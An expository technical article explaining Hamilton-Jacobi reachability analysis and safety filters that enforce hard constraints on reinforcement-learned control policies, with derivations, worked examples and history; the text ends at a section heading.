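# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis for enforcing hard safety constraints on learned policies

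## Hard constraints and states from which failure can no longer be avoided

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method from control theory for keeping a moving system, such as an aircraft or a robot, out of states that count as failure. It uses a mathematical model of how the system moves and a description of failure to compute every state from which the system can still avoid failure, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. This set of states does not depend on which controller is in use, so a runtime check based on it, called a safety filter, can supervise any controller, including one learned by trial and error that nobody fully understands. The exact computation is practical only for systems with a handful of state variables, and much recent research approximates the result with neural networks.

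### States, actions and policies

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, complete enough that the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future. For a car on a straight road two numbers can be enough: its speed and its distance from the obstacle ahead. An action is whatever the controller chooses at that moment, such as how hard to brake. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state:

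$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the disturbance, which covers every bounded influence that the controller does not choose, such as wind, model errors, or another driver's actions. In continuous time, the rule gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. A policy $\pi$, which control engineers call a controller, maps each state to an action.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the starting states and any randomness in the dynamics or the policy. The states, actions, dynamics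 and rewards together are called a Markov decision process.

The policy is now usually a neural network. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, point out that such networks are hard to interpret, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about how a system will behave while it is still learning. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it does on a real vehicle, where one bad action can end the experiment.

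### Penalties, budgets and hard constraints

The simplest way to teach safety is to put it in the reward, for instance by subtracting 100 for a collision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons this rarely guarantees safety: the agent may still accept a collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, the penalty may have the wrong scale, and the learned estimate of future reward may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

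The standard remedy is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which keeps a separate account for safety. Each state carries a cost $c(s)$, for example 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the policy has to keep the expected discounted cost within a budget $\eta$:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le \eta$$

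A hard constraint replaces the budget with a condition on every moment. Let $h(s)$ be a constraint function, a number that is at most 0 when the constraint holds and positive when the state violates it. The problem becomes:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0$$

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected discounted cost and still violate a hard constraint. Suppose a delivery robot can either squeeze through a gap between two parked vans or go around them. The gap earns a total reward of 10, but on one trip in a thousand an unpredictable gust pushes the robot into a van at step 50, and the trip ends with no reward. The detour earns 8 and never ends in a collision. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 50 adds $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ to the discounted cost, so the expected cost of using the gap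 is about 0.0006, roughly one-sixteenth of a budget of 0.01. The best policy under the CMDP therefore takes the gap, and a company that runs 10,000 trips a day should expect ten collisions a day. A penalty of 100 per collision would not change the choice, because it lowers the average reward for the gap only from 9.99 to 9.89. The detour becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds about 1,990.

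Discounting makes matters worse. A policy that collides on every trip, but only at step 500, has an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, which is also within the budget.

Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching* that even an optimal policy for the CMDP can violate the constraint on individual trajectories, because the budget applies to an aggregate over starting states and trajectories. More training therefore does not solve the problem. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with the example of a car, which has to keep its distance at every moment because a crash takes only a single time step, even if the average distance is good.

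An undiscounted expected-cost budget limits the probability of failure, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to relate different kinds of constraint. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per trip therefore keeps the probability of failure on each trip to at most 1%. A statistical limit like this is appropriate for some requirements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of drones in a communication network, where a bound on delay may be statistical, but collision avoidance is a physical constraint that applies to each state.

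In theory, setting the expected-cost budget to zero enforces a hard constraint, because a cost that is never negative and has an expected value of zero must be zero with probability 1. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its hard-constrained problem as this limiting case. But a training algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from sample runs, and a policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each trip has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a failure. A cost that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise also gives no warning that a collision is near.

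Oh and colleagues' hard constraint requires the probability of never failing to be exactly 1, which is usually impossible in a system with unbounded randomness. If gusts of any strength can occur, however rarely, any policy will fail in a strong enough gust. Reachability analysis avoids this problem by assuming a fixed limit on the disturbance, so its guarantee holds only up to that limit.

A hard constraint can also be impossible to satisfy if the system starts in a state where no failure has occurred yet but no action can prevent one.

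### Why the present state is not enough

For example, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared might have to stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle straight ahead. If $x$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the constraint function is $h = 2 - x$. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car needs $30^2 / (2 \times 8) \approx 56$ metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, $h$ is −38, so the constraint holds with a wide margin. But even if the car brakes fully from this instant, it will hit the obstacle at about 16 metres per second. A monitor that checks only $h$ would raise no alarm until the car was 2 metres from impact.

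The safety value function $V(s)$ is the worst value $h$ will ever reach from state $s$ under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. In general, finding $V$ requires solving a differential equation or a recursive version of it. For this car, the best response is clearly to brake fully at once, so simple arithmetic gives $V = 2 - x + v^2/16$, where $v$ is the speed.

| Speed | Distance | $h$ | $V$ | Situation |
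|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m | −38 | −31.75 | can stop easily |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | −58 | −1.75 | can stop if it brakes now |
| 30 m/s | 40 m | −38 | +18.25 | no violation yet, but a crash is certain |
| 10 m/s | 1 m | +1 | +7.25 | already in violation |

The slow car and the fast car at 40 metres have the same $h$, and only $V$ tells them apart. (The model lets the car carry on through the obstacle, which is how $V$ can reach 18.25. The number measures how deep the violation would go.)

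### The safe set and controlled invariance

The failure set contains the states where $h$ is positive. The constraint set contains the states where $h$ is at most 0, including states like that of the fast car at 40 metres. The safe set contains the states where $V$ is at most 0, from which the controller can avoid failure forever. It lies inside the constraint set because the worst value of $h$ from now on cannot be lower than its present value. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) call the states outside the safe set the "effective" unsafe set. From these states, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

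The safe set is useful because it is controlled invariant. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance. (Fisac and colleagues add the word "robust" to indicate that the property holds under any disturbance.) The constraint set in the car example is not controlled invariant, since a car that is 3 metres from the obstacle and moving at 30 metres per second will leave the set under any action. The set of states in which the car is parked at least 2 metres away is controlled invariant, but a controller confined to that set could not move the car.

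The safe set is the largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. From any state in the safe set, the controller can avoid failure forever. Its first action must lead to states from which failure is still avoidable, because otherwise the disturbance could force a failure from there. That action therefore keeps the system in the safe set, so the set is controlled invariant. The safe set also contains every other controlled invariant set inside the constraint set, because the controller can keep the system in such a set indefinitely without a violation.

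Using the largest possible safe set matters for performance, because a controller confined to a smaller one has to avoid some actions that are safe. Yu and colleagues criticise competing methods, such as control barrier functions, on this ground. These methods keep a system safe using an energy-like function, which a designer has often chosen in advance, and the resulting sets tend to be too small. Fisac and colleagues observe that a continuous trajectory can leave a closed set only by crossing its boundary. The controller can therefore take any action in the interior of the safe set and needs to take the safest action only at the boundary. Safety filters are based on this idea.

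Sign conventions and names differ between publications. From here on, $h > 0$ is a violation, $V > 0$ means that the controller can no longer guarantee avoiding one, and the controller tries to minimise $V$. Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues use this sign convention. Fisac and colleagues, Oh and colleagues and *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, use the opposite one, in which failure is negative and the controller maximises the lowest value that the function will reach. Multiplying both functions by −1 and swapping every maximum with a minimum converts one form into the other. In this report's terms, the "safe set" of Yu and colleagues is the constraint set, and their "largest feasible set" is the safe set, which is also called the viability kernel.

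### Origins in pursuit games

The idea of a controller playing against a disturbance comes from military research. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954, was studying how a missile should chase an aircraft and concluded that he could not answer this without also asking how the aircraft should best evade it. One example in his 1951 report *Games of Pursuit*, quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, has a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty parking lot. Isaacs called such problems differential games and published the theory as a book in 1965. The theory's central equation is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name. Its solutions often have kinks where derivatives do not exist, and Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, credits a later notion of generalised solution,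 the viscosity solution, with settling several of the theory's difficulties. Most engineers today use the version that Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) introduced in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They proved that the solution of a time-dependent equation identifies the states from which an adversary can force the system into a target set within a given time, tested the method on two aircraft trying to avoid a collision, and released software for it. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, used reachability to protect a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, while it learned to control its altitude by reinforcement learning on the real hardware. The learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. Fisac and colleagues then built a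 framework that works with any learning algorithm. Their quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing, although the safety analysis treated the vehicle as a point mass.

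## Computing the safe set from the dynamics

The computation takes four inputs: the dynamics $f$, the set $A$ of actions the controller can take, the set $D$ of disturbances it has to withstand, and the constraint function $h$. It produces the safety value function $V$, which determines the safe set and a fallback policy that takes whichever action does most to keep $V$ low. Because the result does not depend on the controller in use, an engineer can finish the calculation before learning starts and has to redo it only when an input changes.

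A common choice for $h$ is the signed distance to the edge of the failure set, positive inside the set and negative outside. Other continuous functions with the same sign give the same safe set. For example, multiplying $h$ by ten also multiplies $V$ by ten, so $V \le 0$ holds in the same states. The engineer needs to know whether the system can avoid failure from a given state, and Bansal and colleagues call a contest with such a yes-or-no outcome a game of kind. Scoring each trajectory by its worst (largest) value of $h$ turns it into a game of degree, whose outcome is a number and can be analyzed with calculus.

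### A game between controller and disturbance

Suppose the system starts in state $s$ at time $t$ and runs until a final time $T$. The score is the highest value that $h$ reaches on the way. The controller tries to make the score low, and an imaginary opponent, who sets the disturbance, tries to make it high:

$$V(s,t) = \sup_{\delta}\ \inf_{a(\cdot)}\ \max_{\tau \in [t,T]} h(s_\tau)$$

Here $a(\cdot)$ is the controller's actions from $t$ to $T$, and $\delta$ is the opponent's strategy, a rule that turns those actions into a disturbance. (Sup and inf mean maximum and minimum, but also cover cases where a player can get arbitrarily close to the best value without attaining it.) The strategy must be non-anticipative, meaning that the disturbance at any moment may depend on the controller's actions up to and including that moment, but not on later ones. As the time horizon $T - t$ grows, $V(s,t)$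 rises towards a limit, which is the safety value function $V(s)$.

Under this rule the opponent moves second at every instant, which can determine who wins. Suppose a robot has to pass through one of two gates, and an opponent can close one. The robot never gets through if the opponent sees its choice before closing a gate, but it always does if it sees which gate is closed before choosing.

The non-anticipative rule lets the disturbance depend on the controller's current action, although real wind does not respond to the controller. Bansal and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a guarantee must cover every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the action the controller has just taken. Mitchell and colleagues compared several possible rules. If the controller and the disturbance were both fixed in advance, the model would not describe a controller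 that responds to its sensors. If the disturbance could depend on the controller's future actions, it would use information that no real disturbance can reflect. Letting both respond only to the current state would fit real controllers best, but it does not lead easily to a differential equation. The non-anticipative rule does, and any error it introduces is conservative because the disturbance can depend on the controller's current action as well as the current state.

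The price is some extra caution. An unknown but constant quantity, such as the mass of a drone's cargo, becomes a disturbance that can jump from one value to another at any moment, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this may be excessively pessimistic. In many systems, though, moving second brings no advantage. CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs*, a set of notes from a robotics group, point out that this is so when the action and the disturbance contribute separately to the motion:

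$$f(s,a,d) = f_0(s) + f_1(s,a) + f_2(s,d)$$

The worst disturbance is then the same whatever the controller does. Wind that simply adds to a drone's velocity is an example.

### The recursion in discrete time

The simplest way to compute $V$ is to divide time into steps. Leave out the disturbance for a moment. The worst value of $h$ along a trajectory is either its value now or its worst value from the next step onwards:

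$$\max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) = \max\Big\{h(s_0),\ \max_{t \ge 1} h(s_t)\Big\}$$

The controller cannot change $h(s_0)$, because the system is already in $s_0$. It can choose the next state $s'$, and the best worst-case value from there is $V(s')$ by definition. Therefore

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a} V(s')\Big\}$$

With a disturbance, the opponent picks the worst next state that the chosen action allows:

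$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a \in A}\ \max_{d \in D}\ V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}$$

Yu and colleagues call the version without disturbance the safety Bellman equation, after the Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, which expresses a state's value as the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The safety version replaces the sum with a maximum, so no number of safe steps can offset one unsafe step. For states with $V \le 0$, the recursion restates that the safe set is controlled invariant.

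A computer can solve the recursion by starting with $V_0 = h$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(s)$ is the worst value within the next $k$ steps. As $k$ grows, this value can only rise or stay the same, so the set of states that still look safe can never grow.

The starting point matters because the recursion has more than one solution. If $C$ is a constant at least as large as the highest value of $h$, then $V = C$ in every state also satisfies the recursion. When $C$ is positive, every state counts as unsafe under this false solution. Starting from $h$ leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) attributes the problem to the update not being a contraction. A contraction brings any two candidate functions closer together, so repeating it leads to the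 same solution from any starting point. Discounting makes the update a contraction, and learned approximations rely on this.

*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh et al., 2019) analyzes other starting points. If the first guess is nowhere higher than the true $V$, the computation still converges to $V$. From any other guess, the result is at least as high as $V$, so it may reject safe states but never accepts unsafe ones. In one test, the computation started from a very pessimistic guess and got stuck with the entire state space marked unsafe, while a guess of zero everywhere gave a safe set that was only slightly too small. An old solution can be reused as the first guess after a small change, such as a heavier load on a quadcopter. In the paper's examples, this was 1.6 times faster than starting again from $h$.

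### The equation in continuous time

Physical models usually give a rate of change instead of a next state, and the same argument then applies to a short interval of length $\Delta$. The worst value from now on is the larger of the worst value during the interval and the worst value after it. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, prove this step formally for a closely related game. If $V$ is smooth, its value at the end of the interval is about $V + \Delta\,(\partial V/\partial t + \nabla V \cdot f)$, so

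$$V \approx \max\Big\{h,\ V + \Delta\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{a}\max_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f\Big)\Big\}$$

Subtracting $V$ from both sides leaves zero on the left. The factor $\Delta$ is positive and cannot change the sign of the expression it multiplies, so it can go. As the interval shrinks, the approximation becomes exact:

$$0 = \max\Big\{h(s) - V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{a \in A}\max_{d \in D}\ \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}, \qquad V(s,T) = h(s)$$

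This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, the central equation of the method. The derivative $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes if the game starts later in the same state. It is never positive, because a later start leaves less time for something to go wrong. The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how steeply $V$ increases with each state variable, and its dot product with the velocity $f$ is the rate at which motion through the state space changes $V$. The Hamiltonian, $\min_a \max_d \nabla V \cdot f$, is the lowest such rate the controller can achieve given the opponent's best response.

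The outer maximum covers two cases. Where $V = h$, the worst moment is now, and good control can keep $V$ from rising. Where $V > h$, the worst moment is still to come, and the expression with the derivatives must be zero, so $V$ stays constant along the trajectory until that moment if both players play their best.

Finding the Hamiltonian is often easy. CMU Intent Lab gives an example with two vehicles, where each driver controls a turning rate and an acceleration. In $\nabla V \cdot f$, each input is multiplied by a coefficient that depends only on the state and the gradient. If the coefficient of the controller's turning rate is negative, the controller should turn at its maximum rate, and otherwise at its minimum rate. The opponent follows the reverse rule. Neither has to search through possible futures, because $V$ already accounts for them.

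Margellos and Lygeros use the same sign for $h$ but let the controller respond to the disturbance, so their equation has the minimum and maximum in the opposite order. The order makes no difference for separable dynamics. Ganai, Gao and Herbert note in their 2024 survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that if $V$ converges over an unlimited horizon, $\partial V/\partial t$ becomes zero and the equation no longer depends on time. The formulation is still standard. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) both start from it, with the opposite sign.

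### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation is valid only if $V$ is smooth, but $V$ often has kinks. For example, when a drone flies toward a pillar, $V$ can have a kink at the states where dodging left and dodging right work equally well. The gradient of $V$ doesn't exist at those states, so the equation can't hold there in the ordinary sense.

One might ask for a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks, but this lets in wrong answers. Suppose a boat without an engine drifts along a canal at up to 1 metre per second in either direction. Let $x$ be its position and $h(x) = -1 - |x|$, so that no position violates the constraint. With $\tau = T - t$ seconds remaining, the boat can drift at most $\tau$ metres closer to $x = 0$, where $h$ has its highest value, −1. The correct answer is therefore

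$$V = \min\{-1,\ -1 - |x| + \tau\}$$

The function $W = -1 - |x| + \tau$, without the limit at −1, equals $h$ when $\tau = 0$. It satisfies the equation away from $x = 0$, because $\partial W/\partial t = -1$, the worst drift raises $W$ at a rate of exactly 1, and $h - W = -\tau$ is not positive. But at $x = 0$, $W = -1 + \tau$, which grows without bound as $\tau$ increases and is positive when more than one second remains. A program that computed $W$ would therefore report certain failure in a problem where failure is impossible.

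A viscosity solution has to pass a test at the kinks as well. Take any smooth function $\varphi$ that touches the candidate solution from above at some point, so that the two are equal there and $\varphi$ is nowhere lower nearby. Put the derivatives of $\varphi$ into the equation in place of the missing ones. The outer maximum must then be at least 0. For a smooth function that touches from below, it must be at most 0. In the boat example, $\varphi = -1 + \tau$ touches $W$ from above at $x = 0$. It is flat in $x$ and has $\partial \varphi/\partial t = -1$, so the two expressions inside the maximum are $-\tau$ and −1. Both are negative, and $W$ fails. (The name comes from an older way of finding such solutions, which adds a little artificial viscosity to smooth out the kinks and then lets it shrink to zero.)

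Margellos and Lygeros prove that the value function of their game is the only function that passes the test everywhere and has the right values at the final time. Without this result, an engineer could not be sure that solving the equation gives the worst future value of $h$.

### Reachable sets and reachable tubes

Removing $h - V$ from the equation leaves a simpler one that answers a different question:

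$$0 = \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{a}\max_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f$$

Its solution scores a trajectory only by the value of $h$ at the final time. The states where this solution is positive form the backward reachable set, from which the opponent can force the system to be in the failure set at exactly time $T$. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the opponent can force the system into the failure set at some time up to $T$. Both are called "backward" because they are computed backward in time from the failure set.

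Suppose a drone with jammed controls is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres ahead and 2 metres thick. The equations of motion do not include the wall, so in the model the drone is inside it between 1.5 and 1.7 seconds from now and far beyond it after 5 seconds. For a horizon of 5 seconds, the drone's present state is therefore in the reachable tube but not in the reachable set. Safety analysis needs the tube, and the safe set is all states outside the tube computed for an unlimited horizon.

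Mitchell and colleagues reached the tube by a different route. They gave the opponent one extra power, to freeze the motion. A controller can then no longer win by driving into the failure set and out the other side before time runs out, because the opponent will stop the system while it is inside. In the sign convention used here, their equation is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max\Big\{0,\ \min_{a}\max_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f\Big\} = 0$$

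The zero inside the maximum stops $V$ from falling as the horizon lengthens, so $V$ reflects a failure at any time within the horizon. Their paper calls the result a reachable set, but the current term is reachable tube.

### The level set method

Few systems have a formula for $V$, so in practice a computer approximates it on a grid. Herbert and colleagues describe the following procedure, given here with the signs converted.

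1. Lay a grid over the constraint set and some margin around it. Store $h$ at each grid point as the first estimate of $V$.
2. Estimate the gradient $\nabla V$ at each point from the differences between neighbouring values.
3. At each point, find the action that minimises $\nabla V \cdot f$ against the worst disturbance. Call the resulting rate $H$.
4. Move one small time step $\Delta$ backward by replacing $V$ with $\max\{h,\ V + \Delta H\}$.
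5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing by more than a chosen threshold.
6. Interpolate between grid points to find where $V = 0$, which is the boundary of the safe set.

The final gradient also supplies the fallback policy:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\min_{a \in A}\ \max_{d \in D}\ \nabla V(s) \cdot f(s,a,d)$$

Engineers call this the level set method because it describes a set by the zero level of a function defined over the whole grid. The set can have any shape, including several separate pieces, and its boundary can run between grid points. An alternative is to compute the shortest time in which the opponent can force a failure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this time can jump at the boundary, which makes it hard to approximate. It is also constant throughout the safe set, so it can't be used there to tell which action is safest.

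Kinks complicate step 2, because a difference taken across a kink mixes two unrelated slopes. Mitchell and colleagues' software gives more weight to neighbours on the smooth side, and a standard approximation of the Hamiltonian keeps the calculation stable. They tested it on a two-aircraft problem with a known exact solution. The largest error was roughly one grid cell and the average error less than 3% of a cell, measured against about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. They also ran about 1,600 examples with traffic data from the control centre in Oakland, California. The precomputed tubes detected every potential conflict and gave three false alarms.

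The numerical error can have either sign, so the computed safe set may include a thin strip of states that are actually unsafe. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to leave a margin at least as wide as the possible error. A finer grid reduces the error, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Worked example: the double integrator

Yu and colleagues test their learning method on a double integrator, a system simple enough to solve by hand. It behaves like a puck on a frictionless track. The state is the position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the controller sets the acceleration $a$, which can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. There is no disturbance. Position and velocity both have to stay within ±5, so

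$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad h(x,v) = \max\{|x|,\ |v|\} - 5$$

The constraint set is a square with an area of 100.

Take a puck that is moving to the right, with $v > 0$. The best it can do is brake fully. At a deceleration of 0.5 it stops after $2v$ units of time and covers a distance of $v^2/(2 \times 0.5) = v^2$. Its highest position is therefore $x + v^2$, and after that it can stay at rest forever. The largest magnitude that either state variable reaches on the way is one of three numbers: the highest position, the distance from the centre at the start if the puck starts on the left, or the initial speed. This gives

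$$V(x,v) = \max\{x + v^2,\ -x,\ v\} - 5 \qquad \text{for } v \ge 0$$

For a puck moving to the left, the mirror image holds: $V(x,v) = V(-x,-v)$.

| Position | Velocity | $h$ | $V$ | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 | can stop at 2 |
| −4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | moving away from the nearer limit |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | stops exactly at 5 if it brakes fully now |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | +3 | satisfies the constraint, but will run on to 8 |

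The state (4, 2) has the same $h$ as (−4, 2), but no action from (4, 2) can keep the system safe. Even under full braking, the system passes position 5 after 0.54 units of time, at a speed of 1.73.

The grid algorithm reaches this result gradually. The estimate at (4, 2) starts at $h = -1$. The gradient of $h$ there is (1, 0), so $\nabla V \cdot f = v = 2$ whatever the acceleration, and a time step of 0.1 raises the estimate to −0.8. As the horizon $\tau$ lengthens, braking begins to affect the estimate, which follows $-1 + 2\tau - \tau^2/4$. It crosses zero at $\tau = 0.54$, when the horizon is first long enough to include the violation. It stops rising at $\tau = 4$, where it equals 3, because the puck has come to rest by then.

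The state (1, 2) lies on the boundary of the safe set, and it shows how the fallback policy follows from the gradient. Near this state $V = x + v^2 - 5$, so the gradient is $(1, 2v) = (1, 4)$, and

$$\nabla V \cdot f = 1 \times v + 4 \times a = 2 + 4a$$

The lowest value is 0, at $a = -0.5$. The other expression in the equation, $h - V$, is −3, so the larger of the two is 0, as required. Any gentler braking lets the puck leave the safe set. At $a = -0.4$, for example, $V$ rises at a rate of 0.4. At (−4, 2), the gradient is (−1, 0), so the acceleration drops out of $\nabla V \cdot f$. Every action then gives the same value, and the fallback policy needs another rule to choose between them.

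The safe set contains the states with $x + v^2 \le 5$ for a puck moving to the right, and their mirror images. At each speed $v$, the safe positions run from −5 to $5 - v^2$, a width of $10 - v^2$, which shrinks to nothing at $v = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The area is

$$2\int_0^{\sqrt{10}} (10 - v^2)\,dv = \frac{40\sqrt{10}}{3} \approx 42.2$$

So a violation is already certain from about 58% of the states that satisfy the constraint. The constraint allows speeds up to 5, but no state with a speed above 3.16 is safe.

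A disturbance shrinks the safe set further. Suppose a gust can add up to 0.1 to the acceleration in either direction, so that $\dot{v} = a + d$. In the worst case the puck decelerates at only 0.4, the stopping distance grows to $1.25v^2$, and the area of the safe set falls to about 37.7. The state (1, 2) is now unsafe, because the puck could reach position 6 before stopping. If the gusts could exceed 0.5, the controller could not counter them, and the safe set would be empty.

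Yu and colleagues computed the ground-truth safe set with the Level Set Toolbox, software that grew out of Mitchell and colleagues' work.

### States exactly on the boundary

A puck at (1, 2) can just avoid a violation, which suggests that states with $V = 0$ belong to the safe set, but in general this is less certain than textbooks have assumed. The level set theorems relate the sign of $V$ to which player wins the game. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found two conditions missing from published versions of these theorems in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

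One condition is that, for each state and action, the velocities the opponent can produce through the disturbance must form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two possible velocities is also possible. Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 theorem lacks this condition and fails in the following example. A point moves forward at a constant speed of 1 towards an obstacle, which is a single point straight ahead. Its sideways velocity is $a + d$, where the controller chooses any $a$ from −1 to 1, but the opponent can only choose −1 or 1 for $d$. To cause a collision, the opponent must bring the sideways position to exactly zero at the moment of arrival. By switching rapidly between −1 and 1, it can keep the point as close to the centre line as it likes, so the value of the game is 0 and the 2005 theorem predicts a collision. But the controller can wait until the opponent has pushed the point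 slightly to one side, then push fully in the same direction. The opponent can cancel this push but cannot bring the point back, so the point misses the obstacle. If the opponent could also choose values between −1 and 1, it could set $d = -a$ throughout and force the collision.

The theorem's other condition is that obstacles must be closed, meaning they include their boundary, and targets that the controller wants to reach must be open, meaning they exclude it. The asymmetry arises because the opponent moves second. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) stated their theorem for closed targets in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, and Hirsch and colleagues give an example where the value is 0 but the opponent can keep the controller from reaching the target.

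The failure set here, $h > 0$, does not include its boundary, so the corrected theorem does not cover it when $V = 0$. The strict cases follow from the definition of $V$. The controller can avoid failure over the horizon where $V < 0$, and the opponent can force failure where $V > 0$. Where $V = 0$, the controller can keep the violation arbitrarily small, but perhaps not at zero. Hirsch and colleagues write that the issue should not be of immediate concern to practitioners. An engineer who leaves a margin for numerical error already avoids $V = 0$.

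### Reaching a target while avoiding failure

Some tasks also require the system to get somewhere, for instance to a landing pad without hitting a building. Let $\ell(s)$ be at most 0 when the system is at the target. A reach-avoid problem scores a trajectory by

$$\min_{\tau \in [t,T]}\ \max\Big\{\ell(s_\tau),\ \max_{\sigma \in [t,\tau]} h(s_\sigma)\Big\}$$

This is at most 0 if, at some time $\tau$, the system is at the target and has not violated the constraint so far. What happens after that does not count. The equation gains one more layer:

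$$0 = \max\Big\{h - V,\ \min\Big\{\ell - V,\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_{a}\max_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f\Big\}\Big\}$$

The inner minimum accounts for reaching the target, and the outer maximum rules out trajectories that enter the failure set before reaching it. Fisac and colleagues showed in 2014 that the same equation works when the target, obstacles and dynamics change over time. Earlier methods had to add time as an extra state variable, which made the grid much larger.

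*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that this equation covers all five standard tasks, including pure avoidance, with suitable choices of $\ell$, $h$ and the values at the final time. It also adds a more general task, in which the controller succeeds by either reaching the target by time $T$ or being in a second region at exactly time $T$. Solving these two problems separately and keeping the better result for each state can miss states from which the controller wins, because the opponent may be able to block either route alone but not both at once.

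## Enforcing the constraint whatever the policy proposes

A safety filter checks each action on its way from the task policy to the motors. Once an engineer has computed $V$, the filter takes only a few lines of code. At every time step it does the following:

1. Read the current state $s$ and the action $a$ that the task policy proposes.
2. Compute the worst safety value the next state could have, $\max_{d \in D} V(f(s,a,d))$.
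3. If this number is at most 0, apply $a$ unchanged.
4. Otherwise, apply the fallback action $a^*(s) = \arg\min_{a \in A} \max_{d \in D} V(f(s,a,d))$.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives this algorithm for systems without a disturbance. Ganai and colleagues list two common names for the scheme, shielding and the least restrictive control law. The second name is accurate because any filter with the same guarantee must also block every action that fails the test in step 3. After such an action, some allowed disturbance can take the system to a state with $V > 0$, and from there the disturbance can force a failure.

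Unnecessary interventions also cause problems, as the US Air Force found with a related system for the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It simulates a recovery manoeuvre instead of looking up $V$, and takes over just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to work. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot had told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

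### Why the filtered system never fails

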